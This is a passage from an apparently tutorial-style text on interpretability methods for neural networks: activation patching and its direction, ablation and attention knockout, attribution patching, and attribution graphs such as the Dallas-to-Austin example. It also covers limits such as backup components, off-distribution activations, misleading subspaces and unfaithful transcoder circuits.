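The shares need not add up to 1, so other activations may each recover just as much as this one. A share of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that this activation accounts for three quarters of the effect.

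The direction of the swap also determines what it tests. Putting a clean value into the changed run tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting a changed value into the clean run tests whether the clean value was necessary for it. The table shows both tests on a hidden unit p, which feeds the output together with another unit q. Both units are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the changed run.

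| Swap | Output = min(1, p+q) | Output = max(0, p+q−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean p into the changed run | Output rises from 0 to 1 | Output stays at 0 |
| Changed p into the clean run | Output stays at 1 | Output falls from 1 to 0 |

p is sufficient but not necessary in the first network, and necessary but not sufficient in the second. A researcher who ran only one test could wrongly dismiss p in one of the networks. Both results hold only for the chosen pair of inputs.

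#### Finding the order of the steps

A well-chosen pair of inputs can show what kind of information an activation holds. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, showed Qwen2-VL-7B three coloured squares and asked for the colour of the square in a given position. They replaced the activation at the last token, one layer at a time, with the activation from a run with different colours and a question about a different position.

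The model's answer after the swap showed what the vector contained. In the example, the model originally answered red. After the swap, it should answer blue if the vector carried only the position of the square in question, because blue was the colour at that position in the original picture, or black, as in the other run, if the vector carried the colour itself.

Across 100 pairs of images, swaps up to layer 19 did not change the answer. Swaps in layers 20 to 22 transferred the position, and swaps in later layers transferred the colour. At the last token, the model therefore seems to identify which square the question is about before it retrieves the colour, an order that a heat map over the picture could not show.

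Cui and colleagues also found that the background around an object contains information about the object's position. Strengthening this signal across the whole image corrected up to 55% of the models' earlier mistakes on ordinary photographs. A patch of background that appears bright on a heat map may therefore contain information about a nearby object.

### Ablation and attention knockout

Ablation removes a component instead of giving it a value from another run. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two common versions. Zero ablation sets an attention head's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset.

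These tests measure different things from patching. If a head adds the same vector for every prompt, swapping its output between two prompts changes nothing, and neither does replacing the output with its average. Setting the output to zero may still damage the model, because later layers may depend on that constant vector. The value vector of an attention sink can serve as such a constant.

Attention knockout stops one position from attending to another. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) set the score for a blocked connection to minus infinity before the softmax. Its weight becomes zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first leaves the others with 0.6 and 0.4. The masking tests of visual heads worked this way.

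A drop in performance after an ablation or knockout is evidence that the model needed the component in that setting. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, since the model may use the component when it is present but perform just as well without it.

### Contribution and necessity can disagree

Attribution methods can also score components inside a network, but the scores may not match the effects of interventions. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared the two in reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers and train it to give better ones.

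A reward model is convenient for this comparison because its output is a single number. The network adds the outputs of its attention and feed-forward steps to a running vector h, and the last layer computes the reward as w·h + b. Each step's direct contribution to the reward is therefore the dot product of w and the vector it added, if we ignore a rescaling of h just before the last layer.

Nadaf ranked the 64 steps in each of two models by their direct contribution and by the effect of patching them. Patching a step meant replacing its output for the preferred of two answers with its output for the other. The table shows the rank correlations between the two measures.

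| Type of comparison | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Four of these six numbers are negative, though all six would be close to 1 if direct contribution predicted the effect of patching. The measures can therefore disagree badly. But each number comes from a single pair of answers, so each model's average covers only three pairs, which is too few to show how often the measures disagree.

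In the Skywork helpfulness example, the last three feed-forward steps contributed most to the reward, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward step had the largest effect, about 30 units.

A unit's direct contribution to the output can differ from the effect of removing it. For example, an early unit may add nothing directly to the output, while two later units each add 3 only when the early one is active. Its direct contribution is 0, yet removing it lowers the output by 6. Conversely, a late unit may contribute 5 while a backup adds 5 only if the late unit is inactive. Removing the late unit then leaves the output unchanged.

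Nadaf gives much the same explanation, that parallel paths compensate for late steps but nothing can compensate for early ones. This doesn't fully explain the results. No later step exists to compensate for the last feed-forward step, so its small patching effect must have another cause, perhaps the final rescaling or the way the swap lined up two different texts. Patching the first step changed the reward by 30 units, although the rewards of the two answers in a helpfulness pair typically differed by only 6.4. This suggests that the swap disrupted the network instead of just exchanging one answer's content for the other's.

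Scores that follow indirect paths through a network agree better with interventions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.72 between such scores and the effect that removing one internal feature has on another. For image generators, *DifFRACT* (2026) reports median correlations of 0.57 to 0.69. These scores can help researchers decide what to test, but they still get many individual effects wrong.

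### A gradient shortcut to patching

Patching takes a separate run for every component. For one pair of answers, patching all 64 steps of the Skywork model took about half an hour, and a model has far more neurons than steps. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from the activations of the two runs and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (clean value − changed value) × slope of the output

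The slope here measures how the output responds to a small change in that activation. If the activation is 3 in the clean run and 1 in the changed run, and the slope is 0.5, replacing the clean value with the changed one should lower the output by about 1. This is gradient times input applied to an internal value, with the changed run as the baseline.

Estimating a swap's effect from the slope fails when the output has saturated, because the slope is then zero even if actually making the swap would change the output. Averaging the slope at points between the two values can correct the estimate, as integrated gradients does for inputs.

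Even perfect estimates for single components would not show how components work together. Testing every combination of n components takes 2ⁿ runs. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a ranking of components. Each training step picks a random number of components to keep and moves the others towards their values from the changed run. It then adjusts the ranking so that the kept components preserve the clean answer.

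On a benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, their method scored 5.6 on average, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. Scores can exceed 1 because a partial network can favour the right answer more strongly than the full one does, so they aren't shares of the behaviour explained. The paper also argues that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply, because the method is trained directly for the task and does not have to satisfy completeness and linearity.

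### Attribution graphs

Knowing that a layer matters doesn't explain much, because a layer does many things at once. Even a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to break the computation into smaller, more understandable units.

Ameisen and colleagues first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward steps. It has millions of units called features, but typically at most a few hundred are active at a token. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

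The features replace the feed-forward steps, but they don't reproduce them perfectly. For a given prompt, the method therefore adds error terms that make up the difference. It also fixes the attention weights and the rescaling factors at the values they had in the original model. With these adjustments, a feature's input is exactly the sum of the contributions it receives from earlier parts of the graph:

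contribution = activation of the source × weight of the connection

If a feature has an activation of 2 and a connection with weight 1.5, it adds 3 to the input of the next feature. The adjusted model is linear between features, so these contributions don't depend on a choice of path.

The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections. The software removes the less influential parts. This cuts the number of features and other nodes roughly tenfold, but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group related features by hand.

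#### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin".

In the graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas". Features for "capital" activated a group of features that promote the names of capitals. This group and the "Texas" features together activated features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained a path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas".

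The graph describes the adjusted model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested these steps in Claude itself. They had named and grouped the features before they measured the effects. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed those capital features instead, the model gave words that were not capitals.

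In the most informative test, the researchers ran a similar prompt about Oakland and identified the features for "California". In the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorized a link from Dallas to Austin would not be expected to give that answer, so this is good evidence that Claude used the state as an intermediate step. It doesn't rule out the memorized link, which seems to have operated alongside that step.

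The researchers used strong interventions, suppressing a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, outside its normal range. Some of the internal effects were also bound to agree with the graph, because the procedure holds earlier activations at their predicted values. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from several laboratories and companies, report the same intermediate step in a smaller model. Gemma-2 2B also activates "Texas" features before those for "Austin", and it too has shortcuts that bypass this step. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace circuits through a model's own neurons, so they don't need to train a replacement model. On questions about cities, states and capitals, they found small sets of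 neurons that encode steps such as going from a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

#### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are among the successes. Even in those examples, the graphs explain only a small part of what the model did.

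Sometimes the error terms hide the important steps. When Claude refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, error terms made up almost all of the graph at the scrambled words. The researchers could see the features related to refusal but could not trace what had activated them.

The graphs also show only active features, but a model's answer may depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model made up an answer may require showing why the "can't answer" features were inactive, which a standard graph does not do.

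The graph also leaves out how the model computes its attention weights, because it treats them as fixed. When Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph correctly links the answer to the earlier "Sally". An attention map would show the same link, but neither explains why the model attended to that word.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap. A head's score for two positions is a product of a query and a key, so if both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. In the "Aunt Sally" example, one important pair consisted of features for the names of aunts and uncles, one at each position. When Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally"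 and predicted other typical names for aunts.

They also examined a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph had linked the answer "B" to the "B" in the prompt, without showing how the model identified the correct option. The new analysis showed that the heads attended to positions with features marking an answer as correct. Moving these features to other options in the prompt supported this explanation. However, the method explains scores before the softmax, so it doesn't automatically show why one position received more attention than the others.

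Researchers have since extended the graphs to other kinds of models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces features through models that take images and text, but still keeps the attention weights fixed. *DifFRACT* applies the approach to image generators. For one model, each graph took an average of 46 minutes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary result that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour.

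Each graph still covers a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Finding the general method requires comparing many prompts.

### Limits of interventions

#### Backup components

A damaged network may use a route that is otherwise idle. Salazar and colleagues studied two routes that visual information can take from the image tokens to the last token of a prompt. It can go there directly, or it can pass through the text tokens first.

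To find which route the model normally uses, they replaced the vectors at the text tokens with those from a run on a different image. With natural photographs, 96.7% of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers to object-recognition questions still followed the original image, so the model normally used the direct route for these questions. For questions about the relative position of two objects, 91.4% of the answers followed the replaced text vectors.

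When the researchers blocked the direct route, models could switch to the text tokens and still do the task. Someone who had only blocked that route might have concluded that it was unimportant. Salazar and colleagues warn that ablation can show what a model could do rather than what it normally does. Earlier studies of text-only language models found that backup mechanisms made up for only part of the loss from ablation.

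One response is to prevent the backups from compensating. Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3% to 10% of Claude's heads to alter its answer in the "Aunt Sally" example. When they held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads had been compensating. Patching in both directions, or removing suspected backups together, can also help.

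Ameisen and colleagues add that necessity is too strict a test of importance. If two mechanisms both contribute to an output and either could produce it alone, neither is necessary, but both belong in an account of what the network did.

#### Values the network never produces

An intervention may also put a network into a state that no input would produce. Zero ablation is an obvious example, and Kadem and Zheng describe mean ablation as a way to reduce the problem. Patching uses real activations, but it combines values from two runs in a way that may never occur naturally.

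Researchers can measure how unusual a patched activation is. Nadaf's software compares the activation's distance from the average with the normal variation in each direction. It then separates unusual activations that hardly affect the output from those that affect it a lot, which may have triggered an unrelated process. The check can flag a doubtful result, but an activation within the normal range may still be wrong for the prompt.

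#### Misleading directions

Researchers often patch only one direction in an activation vector, hoping to isolate a single piece of information. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that this can create an illusion. For example, suppose a vector has two entries, (u, v), where u differs between two prompts but the rest of the network doesn't use it, while v affects the output but is 0 for every normal prompt.

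The vector (u, v) is (−1, 0) for the first prompt and (1, 0) for the second. The network reads only v, which stays at 0 in normal use. If a researcher patches only the diagonal direction, in which u and v rise together, the first vector moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because v is now 1, which misleadingly suggests that the network stores the relevant information along the diagonal.

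Patching the whole vector reveals the mistake, because the first vector becomes (1, 0), v stays at 0, and the output doesn't change. This check is useful but not decisive. A vector can contain two real effects that cancel out, so patching all of it can change nothing even when each direction matters. Researchers can also look at how each direction varies on ordinary inputs and whether it affects later layers.

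#### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one set of internal steps may fit the same evidence (Méloux et al., 2025; Sutter et al., 2025). This problem grows as researchers have more freedom in how they match activations to steps. If the match involves a complicated calculation, that calculation may perform the steps that they hope to find in the network.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows a related failure in attribution graphs. It uses a toy network with four inputs, a, b, c and d, that gives a positive output only if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer checks each pair, and the second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly, but it computed the final answer directly from the inputs and used no second-layer features. The real network can't do this, because removing its single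 second-layer neuron destroys the answer.

Training encourages such shortcuts because it rewards the transcoder for keeping few features active. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to later layers adds little to the training penalty. The longer account of this work reports indirect evidence from real models. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer separately showed no such imbalance.

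In the published discussion of these results, one reader suggested testing the toy transcoder on inputs other than the two values used in training, where the shortcut should give wrong outputs. The reader cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it led to wrong predictions about new inputs. The researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can both give the right product for every pair of numbers yet use different steps.

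The reader's standard is enough for someone who only needs to predict outputs. But the shortfall and excess networks also give the same output for every input, and only an intervention on the hidden unit can distinguish them. A proposed circuit should therefore predict what happens when researchers change the original network's activations, including changes they did not use to find the circuit. If two circuits pass every test so far, researchers need an intervention for which the circuits predict different results.
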